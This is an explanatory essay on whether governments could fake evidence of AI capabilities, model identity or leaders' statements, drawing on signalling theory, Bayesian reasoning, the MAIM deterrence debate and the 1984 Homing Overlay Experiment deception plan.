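# Whether Governments Could Fake Proof of AI Capabilities or Identity

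## What counts as evidence of an AI capability or identity

Governments learn about artificial intelligence mostly from evidence that others supply, such as company announcements, test scores, leaked papers, satellite images of data centres and recordings of officials. A government could try to fabricate some of this evidence to make its own AI look stronger or weaker to a rival, or to get another country blamed for an attack that an AI system carried out. Whether a competent rival would believe the forgery depends on the kind of evidence, who examines it, and how many of the rival's sources the forger controls.

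People often misread evidence of AI capabilities even when nobody has forged it. According to *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, decision-makers already make high-stakes decisions about AI regulation, funding and deployment based on questionable interpretations of test results.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training, an automated process that adjusts the program until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training produces the weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it or put another name on it. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests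 to the model and receive its output. The customer sees the output and the name on the service but cannot inspect the weights directly.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Analysts count it in arithmetic operations or chips. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. No benchmark covers everything a modern system might do. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, belong to a class that *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines as models "that can be applied to an extremely large variety of tasks".

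### Capability, identity and authenticity

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a stated task at a stated level. Model identity concerns which trained model produced an output and who developed that model. Authenticity concerns whether a person, such as a president or chief executive, made the statement that a recording or document attributes to them.

Evidence can be sound on one of these points and false on another. Suppose a ministry shows visiting officials a system that solves hard engineering problems, but secretly sends each problem to a foreign company's model over an API. The capability is real, but the system's claimed identity is false. Or suppose a head of state boasts about a nonexistent system in a speech that thousands of people attend. The speech is clearly authentic, but the capability claim is false.

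The word "leader" causes some confusion in this subject because it can mean either the country or company with the strongest AI systems or the person who heads a state or company. Evidence about the first kind of leader concerns capabilities, while evidence about a head of government's words concerns whether those words are authentic. Authentic words bear on capabilities only if the speaker knows the facts and is telling the truth.

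A forger may want to make their own AI look stronger than it is (inflating), make it look weaker (understating), or plant false evidence about someone else's AI (framing), for example by inventing a breakthrough in a rival's laboratory. Framing also includes false flags, in which the planners of an act arrange its traces to point to another party.

Inflating an AI system's capabilities and understating them require different evidence. A forger who inflates them usually claims that the system can do at least a certain amount (a lower bound), and has to produce something that looks like that performance. Understating them means claiming that the system can do no more than a certain amount (an upper bound). Poor performance is easy to produce, but it gives a careful audience little reason to accept that claim, because a bad result may come from a weak model, a clumsy prompt, or an operator who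 wanted a bad result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, explains that even an honest developer has difficulty proving with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, because results depend heavily on the particular test examples and the wording of the prompt.

### What an honest score supports

Most public arguments about AI capability rest on benchmark scores, but even an accurate score often supports a weaker claim than the one people base on it. In a brief, Stanford HAI recommends that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality that a test cannot measure directly. For example, arithmetic accuracy is a criterion, and a high score on it supports the claim that a model can serve as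 a calculator but gives hardly any support to the claim that the model is intelligent, because intelligence is a construct. Stanford HAI's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions, whose results people often cite to support inflated claims about general reasoning.

A claim about AI becomes harder to support as it grows more abstract. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of test validity to machine learning, argues that more abstract conclusions depend on stronger conditions, each of which needs its own support and gives critics another way to challenge the inference. Others can check a government's claim to a specific score on a specific test, but almost no available test could confirm or refute a claim of "superiority in AI", which makes the broader claim more useful to a forger.

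Many benchmarks are poor measures of what they claim to test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition, and for slightly under half the developers published no argument or data to show that the test measured it. The problem extends to tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines widely used agent benchmarks and reports that nobody has assessed their grading step in a way that lets a reader convert a raw score into an estimate of capability, so a score of 82% does not show that the agent has 82% of the intended capability.

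That is a strict standard, and a score can fall short of it and still be useful. To count as evidence, a score only has to be more likely to come from a system with the claimed capability than from one without it. The criticism does establish that even an honest score can leave considerable uncertainty about what a system can do. A forger can exploit that uncertainty by attaching an exaggerated description to a true score, without fabricating anything. If the system then disappoints in use, the forger can point out that honest developers' scores often fail to predict real-world performance too.

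### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Evidence about an AI capability can be ranked roughly by how much a forger would have to control in order to fake it.

1. An assertion, such as a press release or a minister's speech. It costs the speaker almost nothing, whether it is true or false.
2. A leaked document. The audience gives it extra credit because the author apparently did not mean them to see it, but the content is still an assertion.
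3. A recorded demonstration. Viewers watch the system appear to work, on a task that the presenter picked and in the take that the presenter kept.
4. A reported score. The number refers to a known set of tasks, so outsiders can compare it with other scores and, if they ever get access, try to reproduce it.
5. Physical infrastructure, meaning data centres, chips and power supply. Outsiders can observe some of it without the owner's permission, and building it costs real money.
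6. Public access, through an API or published weights. Strangers can put their own questions to the system for as long as they like.
7. A supervised test on fresh problems, in which someone other than the claimant sets tasks that the claimant has not seen and watches the system attempt them.

This ranking is a rule of thumb, and its middle is the least certain part. A data centre is harder to fake than a score, but it is evidence of what a country could train or run, and a country with many chips may still have a mediocre model. Public access ranks near the top but doesn't establish identity, since an API user cannot see whose weights produced the answer.

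The ranking is also better for judging whether a state is inflating its own capabilities than whether it is framing a rival. A state with a powerful system could provide stronger evidence by opening access or accepting a test, so an audience may fairly wonder why it offers only a video. A government that truly discovers a rival's secret project does not possess the system, so its evidence will usually be documents, intercepted messages and photographs. A government framing a rival would offer the same things. Weak evidence is therefore more suspicious in a boast than in an accusation, and an audience has to judge an accusation mostly by where its materials came from.

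### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis developed a general version of this ranking in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes its two categories, signals and indices. Signals are messages about an actor's intentions that the actor can send "on the cheap". Indices are evidence about the actor's expected behaviour that is too costly, or too integral to what the actor is, to fake. An announcement of a new model is a signal, while the electricity that a large training run consumes is closer to an index, because the developer cannot train the model without it.

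Jervis argues that people who want to project an image have many ways to manipulate indices as well as signals, so an audience cannot simply ignore signals and trust indices. Kecskemeti, who reviewed the book for the *American Political Science Review* in 1972, called this argument its most fascinating part. He also explained the opposing view that speakers choose their words but reveal inflections and changes in heartbeat involuntarily, so listeners use these to judge the words. An index persuades only because the audience believes the visible trace is linked to the hidden fact, and a forger who learns which traces the audience watches can manipulate them. For example, a government that knows a rival is measuring its electricity use can burn extra electricity.

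Snyder treats the pair as equivalent to what later scholars call "cheap talk" and "costly signals", but the match is imperfect for AI. A capable system can solve new and difficult problems with little effort, while an incapable one cannot solve them without outside help. Correct answers work as an index because they are integral to the capability, not because they are expensive. A data centre's cost makes it hard for a poor country to imitate, but a rich country could still build one for show.

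### Convincing to whom

Evidence that fools one audience may fail at once with another, so a claim that evidence is convincing needs to specify the audience. Members of the public mostly learn of a claim through news reports and short clips. They seldom see the underlying files, and a first impression can influence them before a correction arrives. An intelligence service can compare the item with years of earlier reporting and can wait before judging it. An inspector with a right of access can ask for something the forger did not prepare, so the forger must be able to answer questions they cannot predict.

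Leaders and analysts in the same government may also weigh the same material differently. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how American officials judged Soviet intentions under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. She drew on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The cases best fitted what she calls the selective attention thesis, which holds that political leaders rely on their own expectations and on vivid, personal information, such as impressions from face-to-face meetings, even when the other side gave up nothing to supply it. Intelligence organisations give priority to the adversary's military inventory, where they have built up expertise.

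She studied intentions and did not try to establish whether the officials judged them correctly, so her findings apply to AI capabilities only by analogy. Still, the analogy suggests that a forger would choose different materials for different readers. A visiting prime minister might give a live demonstration too much weight, while the prime minister's analysts ask about chips.

In Yarhi-Milo's account, observers disagree about what counts as an index because they hold different theories about which traces go with which hidden facts. An analyst who thinks that compute largely determines capability will treat a new data centre as strong evidence, while one who thinks that research talent matters more will give it little weight. Yarhi-Milo also describes how officials who already distrust an adversary tend to explain away even costly reassurance as a trick. Forged evidence that understates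 a capability would be unlikely to convince these officials, but they might readily believe a frightening exaggeration.

### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' theorem gives a precise form to all this. It combines what an audience believed before with the strength of the new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a certain AI capability, which corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. It then obtains a demonstration that had a 0.9 probability of appearing if the capability were real and a 0.3 probability if it were fake. Multiplying the original odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives posterior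 odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%, which is more than double the service's initial estimate but still below 50%.

Further evidence of the same strength multiplies the odds again, provided that it is independent. Independent means here that, given whether the claim is true, the appearance of one item makes the others no more or less likely. Four such items give a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the probability reaches about 95%. If one forger controls all four and they add nothing to each other, the combined ratio is still 3 and the answer stays at 43%. The starting belief matters a great deal as well:

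| Belief beforehand | After one item | After four independent items | After four items from one forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 45% | 3% |
| 20% | 43% | 95% | 43% |
| 60% | 82% | 99% | 82% |

A forger raises the second number in the ratio, the probability that the evidence would appear even if the claim were false. If the forger can produce a demonstration as reliably as a real system could, both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1, and an audience that understands this still gives the claim a 20% probability. The forger gains only while the audience underestimates the forger's ability to fake the demonstration.

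The rule also applies to missing evidence. With the original numbers, the demonstration would be absent only 10% of the time if the capability were real and 70% of the time if it were fake, so its absence should cut the service's belief from 20% to about 3%. But a state with a real system might keep it secret. If the chance of seeing a demonstration from such a state is only 0.4, its absence lowers the belief only to about 18%.

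Yarhi-Milo's work suggests that decision-makers may not follow the rule, since some do not revise their beliefs even when they receive valuable and costly information. For those who do try to follow it, the hard part is usually deciding whether the sources are separate. A defector, an intercepted message, a press leak and a video look like four separate sources, but one deceiver could be behind all of them. Godson and Wirtz observe in *Strategic Denial and Deception* that deceivers use several channels of communication, which sometimes include the target's own intelligence sources.

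Even a modest suspicion that one party controls every channel can noticeably weaken the combined evidence. If the service in the example has all four items but sees a one-in-ten chance of such control, whether or not the claim is true, its confidence falls from 95% to 82%. A fifth item of the same kind, open to the same suspicion, would raise it only to 83%. Ruling out common control would bring it back to 95%.

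## When a government gains by faking

Even a government that controls several of a rival's sources can lose by using them to deceive. Forgeries cost money, and if one is exposed, the rival will doubt whatever else the government says. A rival that believes the forgery may still react in a way the forger did not want. Theories of bargaining and war help explain why states take these risks, and why audiences still believe some signals from states that have reason to lie.

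### Why rivals misrepresent their strength

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that rational states ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two states that bargain over $100. Either can choose war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

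A state that seems stronger can demand a larger share of what is in dispute. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so either state can demand up to about $70. If one convinces the other that its chance of winning is 70%, the other values war at $10, and the bluffer can demand almost $90. But if the opponent doubts the bluff and the bluffer insists on its demand, they fight, and the bluffer gets a war worth $30. Fearon also considers two states that are each certain of victory. Each values war at $80, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

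The states could avoid this outcome by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its capability or its willingness to fight to deter challenges and win concessions. It may also hide its capability if revealing it would make the state vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack.

These incentives can make honest statements useless too. If state A would seize less territory whenever state B announced that it would fight, B would make the announcement whether or not it meant to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. In Fearon's model, A makes the same demand whatever B says, as long as the announcement itself does B no harm. He allows for an exception when states deal with each other often enough to build reputations.

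In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to bluff. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Fearon's example of concealed strength is Japan's war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence and knew how much his army had improved, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake by announcing its strength, because the Russians had no reason to believe it. Explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. A government with a secret AI system faces a similar problem, because simply announcing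 the system proves little and explaining it fully may give away the advantage.

### Why audiences believe some signals

Audiences can learn from a signal if sending it is harder for a pretender than for an honest sender. *Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), develops this idea for education, which talented workers can use to show employers their ability. The model assumes that the signal costs less for more productive workers, an assumption that the reference article *Signalling (economics)* describes as critical. If everyone invested equally in education, employers could not use it to tell workers apart.

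Suppose a government gains the equivalent of 5 units of resources if a rival believes that it has an advanced AI system. A government with such a system would use 1 unit to solve a set of new engineering problems in front of witnesses. A government without one would use 8, because it would have to assemble hidden experts or secretly use a foreign model. Only the government with the system would gain more than it used, so only it would hold the demonstration, and the rival could believe it. If faking took only 4 units, both governments would hold the demonstration and the rival would learn nothing from it.

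Fearon applies the same condition to states. A signal reveals something about a state's resolve or capability only if a weaker or less determined state might not want to send it. His examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, and making public commitments that would lose leaders support at home if they proved false. He warns that these signals do not remove the danger of miscalculation and may increase it, since a state may have to run a real risk of war to show that it is serious.

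### What an audience can infer from silence

An audience can sometimes learn from what a government declines to show. Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News* analyses a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes the missing facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

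Suppose a country's best AI system is at level 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a rival considers each level equally likely. The country can prove its true level without giving anything up, and it cannot fake the proof. If countries at every level stayed silent, the rival would estimate 2.5, so a country at level 3 or 4 would gain by proving its level. Once those countries do so, the rival can infer that a silent country is at level 1 or 2, and lowers its estimate to 1.5. A country at level 2 then gains by proving its level too, so only a country at level 1 stays silent.

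The inference is reversed if the country wants to seem harmless. A rival that fears a powerful secret project may treat a refusal to open a laboratory as evidence that something dangerous is inside. Silence is evidence against whatever the government is trying to prove, so an audience has to know what that is before it can interpret the silence.

Milgrom's conditions rarely hold in full for AI. Proof may be expensive or reveal military secrets, and outsiders may not know whether a government has anything to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the pressure to disclose everything can break down when the audience is unsure what the sender knows. Withholding good news can also be sensible (To 2005). Among senders who have good news, the weakest gain most from announcing it, so an announcement can make a strong sender look weak. A country that everyone already expects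 to lead in AI might therefore say little about a modest success.

### Secret capabilities

Some military capabilities work only while they remain secret. According to the abstract of Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (*International Security*, winter 2019/20), adversaries may find ways to reduce the advantage if a state reveals such a capability, but they won't be impressed by one they don't know about. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it.

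Some AI capabilities are much easier to counter than others once rivals know about them. A system that breaks into networks through a particular software flaw loses much of its value when the network's owner learns of the flaw and fixes it, but a system that designs better materials may remain just as useful after rivals hear about it. A government therefore has more reason to hide the first system than the second.

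Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that states can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. A government might likewise publish an AI system's results and keep the training method secret. Honest governments have good reasons to do this, so a government that fakes a result has a plausible excuse for refusing to explain it.

Holmes also describes how appearances can mislead without any false statement. During the Cold War, Soviet designers piled missiles, guns and antennas onto the upper decks of warships, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The strategist Edward Luttwak, whom Holmes cites, judged the American technology far superior, but the Soviet ships looked more formidable.

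In *Selective Disclosure*, the defence analyst Mahnken (2020) suggests that the United States could hint at capabilities that do not exist to deter competitors and complicate their planning. He thinks that hints about poorly understood areas of science could also make competitors waste money on a response. AI fits that description because even specialists disagree about what the next generation of systems will do.

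Mahnken says that the kind of bluff he recommends would require channels that the competitor finds credible, knowledge of how the competitor's bureaucracy responds, and coordination among agencies with different interests. He also urges the United States to be sceptical of Chinese and Russian capabilities that look "too good to be true".

### A simple model of when faking pays

A forger weighs the benefit of being believed against the cost of the forgery and the risk of exposure. Let B be the benefit if the audience believes the fake, c the cost of producing it, P the penalty if the audience exposes it, and q the probability of exposure. If belief and exposure are the only possible outcomes, the forger's expected gain is:

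(1 − q)B − qP − c

The forger pays c in either case. The expected gain is positive when:

q < (B − c) / (B + P)

With B = 10, c = 6 and P = 10, the threshold is 4/20, or 0.2. Faking pays if the chance of exposure is below 20%. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers only illustrate how the threshold moves when the cost or the penalty changes:

| Cost of faking (B = 10) | No penalty (P = 0) | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 30 |
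|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

Raising the cost from 6 to 9 cuts the threshold to a quarter, while tripling the penalty from 10 to 30 only halves it. If the cost exceeds the benefit, a government never gains by faking, even if the audience cannot detect it. Spence's signals work best in this situation. A government with a poor reputation may face a small penalty, since other states already distrust it and exposure would barely change their opinion.

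The model leaves out the possibility that the audience neither believes the forgery nor exposes it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of belief, a 10% chance of exposure and a 40% chance that the audience remains doubtful. The expected gain is 5 − 1 − 6 = −2, so the forger should expect to lose even though the chance of exposure is well below the 20% threshold.

If a fake breakthrough only has to go undetected until the end of a summit, the forger may collect the whole benefit even if the fake is exposed later. The gain is then B − qP − c, and the threshold with the original numbers rises to 4/10, or 40%. A claim that has to last for years gives the audience more chances to expose it, and the forger may have to keep paying to maintain it.

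Forgers can also spend more to avoid detection. In the original example, each additional unit of spending must lower the chance of exposure by at least 5 percentage points to pay for itself. The audience can respond by examining the evidence more closely. It may also notice that governments have more reason to fake and start to discount all evidence of that kind, so honest governments are less likely to be believed too.

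The model treats B as a fixed reward for being believed. This is its least realistic assumption for AI, because the audience's response may harm the forger. The value of being believed depends on whether the forger is inflating its own capability, understating it, or framing another party.

### The danger of seeming too strong

A government that exaggerates its AI capabilities may deter an attack, win concessions or persuade smaller countries to side with it. In Holmes's account of Green and Long's argument, states and societies tend to side with likely winners. The exaggeration may also lead a rival to spend heavily on catching up. Mahnken would count that spending as a benefit if it is wasteful, but a rival that builds more data centres in response to a faked breakthrough could end up taking the lead.

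A convincing exaggeration could also provoke an attack. Fearon describes how war can start even when neither side misjudges the other's strength. A rising state cannot credibly promise to keep its demands modest once it becomes powerful, so a declining state may attack while it still has the chance.

Suppose that controlling everything in dispute is worth 1 unit a year, and each state values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. Control of everything forever is then worth 10. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war now but would lose 1 unit by fighting, so attacking is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If it expects its rival's chance of victory to rise from 50% to 55% next year, peace can be worth up to 4.15, and it has no reason to attack. If it expects the rival's chance to rise to 90%, peace is worth at most 1, less than attacking, even if the rival concedes everything in the first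 year.

A forged AI breakthrough that changed the expected figure from 55% to 90% would therefore give the declining state a reason to attack. The forger would face a war without the system its enemy feared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. It concludes that the inability to make credible promises contributes even more to the risk of war than private information does.

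### Sabotage and the incentive to hide progress

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage a rival that seems close to dominance through AI. They argue that the rival threatens other states' survival whether it keeps or loses control of a very powerful system. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

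The analogy with mutual assured destruction is incomplete, because MAIM relies on preventing a project from succeeding rather than on retaliating after an attack. A state might begin with a cyberattack on a training run and escalate to missiles if that failed. States would then have a reason not to bid aggressively for dominance, because they would expect others to disable the project.

This form of deterrence requires states to know roughly what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several other conditions that such deterrence may not meet. States need clear red lines that they can monitor and communicate, and the state making the threat needs the ability and the will to carry it out. The target must also respond to incentives as the threatening state expects.

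*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states cannot observe AI progress reliably enough for MAIM to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively visible, but new algorithms and more efficient training can matter just as much. Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to interpret, or happen across many laboratories at once. Closer monitoring would involve espionage, which a rival might take as an attempt to steal the technology.

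The commentary's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after developing it for considerably less than leading American models cost. Senior American policymakers said it surprised them. The episode is good evidence that people who watch spending and hardware can underestimate a developer, but weaker evidence that a state could hide a finished system for long, since DeepSeek released the model itself.

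Poor observation can lead to two serious mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and take this for an attempt to build superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design and discover too late that China has moved ahead. AI Frontiers argues that a leading state has good reason to encourage the second mistake by spreading false information that understates its progress, because a rival that sees no threat will not attack it.

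MAIM therefore gives governments a reason to understate their progress, which would itself weaken MAIM. In the threshold model, the benefit of understating is the project's survival, which could be worth far more than a diplomatic concession. Understating may also be easy, because the government can hide real results instead of inventing false ones. Exposure could still be very damaging. A rival that discovers the deception learns that the project is further ahead than it thought and that the government wanted to hide this, and both make sabotage more likely.

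Understating also means giving up the advantages of being feared. A government cannot easily convince a rival that its AI is both too weak to attack and strong enough to deter an invasion. It may try to tell allies and rivals different things, but they compare what they hear.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate part of the observability problem. They call for ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and suggest that AI-assisted verification could help if development later becomes less centralised. The commentary replies that the verification tools do not yet exist and might arrive only after a project has passed the critical point. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect espionage and sabotage to be relatively easy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly suggests that if dangerous capabilities require very large training runs, these may be relatively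 easy to sabotage. That would make complete deception harder for the leading state, though it would not reveal to a rival how capable the resulting model was.

### How a forger could exploit a rival's fear

A state that fears missing a real threat might act on evidence it thinks is probably false. Suppose it thinks it would lose 90 units by failing to stop a genuine bid for dominance and 10 by attacking a harmless project. Attacking then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a genuine bid is above 10%.

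Suppose a third country wants this state to attack its rival. The state initially sees a 5% chance that the rival has a secret project. The third country plants a document that the state judges to be three times as likely to appear if the project exists as if it does not. The document raises the probability to about 14% by Bayes' theorem, which is above the threshold. The state still thinks there is an 86% chance that the project does not exist, but attacking now seems safer.

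Framing another country could therefore succeed with weaker evidence than a government would need to prove its own superiority. Most of the harm from a mistaken attack would also fall on others, although the framed country and the deceived one could both turn against the government if the fake were exposed. The danger is greatest when the audience must act quickly, because with more time it might find out whether the document is genuine.

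The calculation depends heavily on how much harm a mistaken attack would do. If attacking a harmless project could start a nuclear war, the loss might be 900 units instead of 10, and the threshold would rise from 10% to about 91%. The planted document would then have almost no effect on the decision.

The disagreement about MAIM is partly about how much a state would be harmed by falling behind in AI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not provide a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them. Most contributors to the volume define AGI as AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks. If Fearon is right, falling behind is less catastrophic than MAIM's proponents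 assume, and a nuclear-armed state has less reason to attack on weak evidence.

Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote a separate RAND critique of MAIM, argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Fear that a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike could motivate an attack, even though such a strike might be impossible in practice. What the target's leaders already fear therefore matters more to a forger than whether those fears are realistic.

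### Whether better information would make rivals safer

If uncertainty makes forgeries useful, more information about rivals' progress might make them less so. Sarah Kreps makes a version of this argument in her volume with colleagues. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states do not know what their rivals can do or intend. A faster and more transparent race, she argues, might be more stable because it would give everyone similar expectations.

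Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in another chapter that speed is itself dangerous. Competition encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security, and the consequences worsen as systems become more powerful. Better information could help a state avoid chasing a breakthrough that a rival faked. But it could also show the state that it really is falling behind, which would increase the pressure to take risks.

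Fearon's theory may explain why transparency has mixed effects. Accurate information helps when two states overestimate their own chances or misunderstand each other's strength. It helps much less when one state is pulling ahead and cannot credibly promise to use its future power with restraint. Accurate evidence of that lead may then provoke an attack, just as a convincing forgery could.

### Making restraint believable

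A leading state that fears sabotage has an alternative to hiding its progress, which is to convince its rivals that it will not use its advantage to destroy them. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes four ways in which states and companies can make statements about their intentions costly:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or politically expensive to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
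- Sunk costs come at the start, as when a government builds expensive testing facilities.
- Instalment costs continue into the future. A government might accept long-term accounting of the chips in its data centres.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later. CSET's examples include investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret more easily.

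Some of these signals protect against deception better than others. A rich government could build a testing centre and still run a secret project elsewhere. Continuing checks on its chips would give outsiders more chances to notice something wrong, provided they could find all the chips. CSET warns that signals can also have unintended meanings, and that private companies may send messages that conflict with their government's.

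*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure adversaries who expect it to gain overwhelming power from AI. Costs that are large today may be trivial to a country whose economy has grown enormously, so an aggressive government could accept them, behave peacefully until it had the advantage, and then break its promises. Rivals may also doubt that a sincere government will stay sincere, since its leaders can be replaced and power may change the ambitions of those who remain.

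Brundage, who favours investment in ways to signal that AI is harmless, describes further obstacles in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. The same AI system can have both harmless and harmful uses, and proving its safety may require a developer to reveal security or commercial secrets. He adds that some militaries, rather than reassure others, may try to make a system seem more threatening for deterrence.

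Hendrycks and Khoja, whom Patell and Guest quote, claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would probably be incomplete if adversaries were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it against them. But adversaries may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that it would last. Reassurance then only has to reduce their fear enough to make an attack unattractive. A government that hides its lead risks losing the ability to reassure rivals, because a rival that finds the hidden system will have little reason to believe the government's promises about how it will use the system.

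## What government resources add to a deception

A government can use what it already has to make a forgery less expensive and less likely to be exposed. It owns test ranges and laboratories where it can stage a success with real equipment. It has genuine secrets that it can give away as bait, and it can prosecute employees who reveal the rest. Its intelligence services can also keep a deception going for decades, which few private fraudsters could do. Several Cold War cases show how governments used these advantages, though what the deceivers did is usually easier to establish than what the other side believed.

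### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the US Army ran four tests in 1983 and 1984 of a missile designed to destroy nuclear warheads in space by crashing into them. Earlier American interceptors carried nuclear warheads to make up for their poor aim, according to *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (The Eagle, 2007), a history by the Army's missile defence command. The new interceptor had an infrared sensor to find the target by its heat. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (Spencer, Walter et al., 1994), a report by the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, says the Army wanted to find out whether the sensor could track something resembling a Soviet warhead and steer the interceptor into it. For each test, the Army launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein in the Pacific.

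The first three interceptors missed. *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Congressional Research Service, 2007) attributes two of the failures to hardware and the other to software errors in the onboard computer. On 10 June 1984, the fourth interceptor hit its target about 100 miles above the ocean. The Reagan administration presented the hit as the first proof that its proposed shield against nuclear missiles was feasible, according to *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993). President Reagan had announced the shield, called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", in March 1983.

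GAO found that the Defense Department also had a plan to make near misses look like hits. Explosives on the target would destroy it even if the interceptor flew past, according to *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (European Stars and Stripes, 1994), a press account of the findings. The planners hoped to influence Soviet perceptions of American missile defences, arms control talks and Soviet spending on countermeasures.

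The plan was in place for the first two tests but affected neither, because the interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to fool anyone. The Defense Department dropped the plan before the third test. Because the government owned a test range, it could stage a very realistic fake, with a real missile and a real explosion in space. But the fake could work only if the interceptor came close to its target, since an explosion with no interceptor nearby would have revealed the deception to the Soviet Union.

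### Rival accounts of the 1984 hit

The plan became public only after the Cold War, and the first reports described a much worse deception. In August 1993, the New York Times quoted four unnamed former Reagan administration officials who said that the successful fourth test was itself faked. *Star Wars 'fake' fooled the world* (Reeves, 1993) quotes one project scientist from the newspaper's report, who said that his team had put a radio beacon on the target and a receiver on the interceptor. He said that another failure would have cost the project hundreds of millions of dollars in congressional funding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the officials also said that Caspar Weinberger, then defence secretary, had approved a wider programme of deception.

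Weinberger called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd". William Inglis, the civilian test director, agreed that the missiles carried beacons but said that they were there for safety, so that the ground crew could track them. Les Aspin, the new defence secretary, ordered an inquiry, and Senator David Pryor asked GAO to investigate. Its report confirmed part of the story and rejected the most serious charge:

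| Question | Officials quoted in 1993 | GAO in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a plan to deceive the Soviet Union? | Yes | Yes, for the first two tests |
| What guided the interceptor in the fourth test? | A beacon on the target | Its own infrared sensor |
| Did the interceptor hit the target in the fourth test? | Only because the team rigged the test | Yes, and the collision destroyed the target |
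| Did the Defense Department mislead Congress? | Yes | It did not tell Congress about the plan, but it described the test results accurately |

GAO's account of the fourth test is more convincing than the 1993 account, which relied on anonymous recollections, because GAO's investigators examined test data and records. But GAO depended on records from the department that had planned the deception. It also found that the Army had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to detect and had not told Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because the Army was unsure how well the sensor would perform. Pryor still thought it was part of a pattern of deception.

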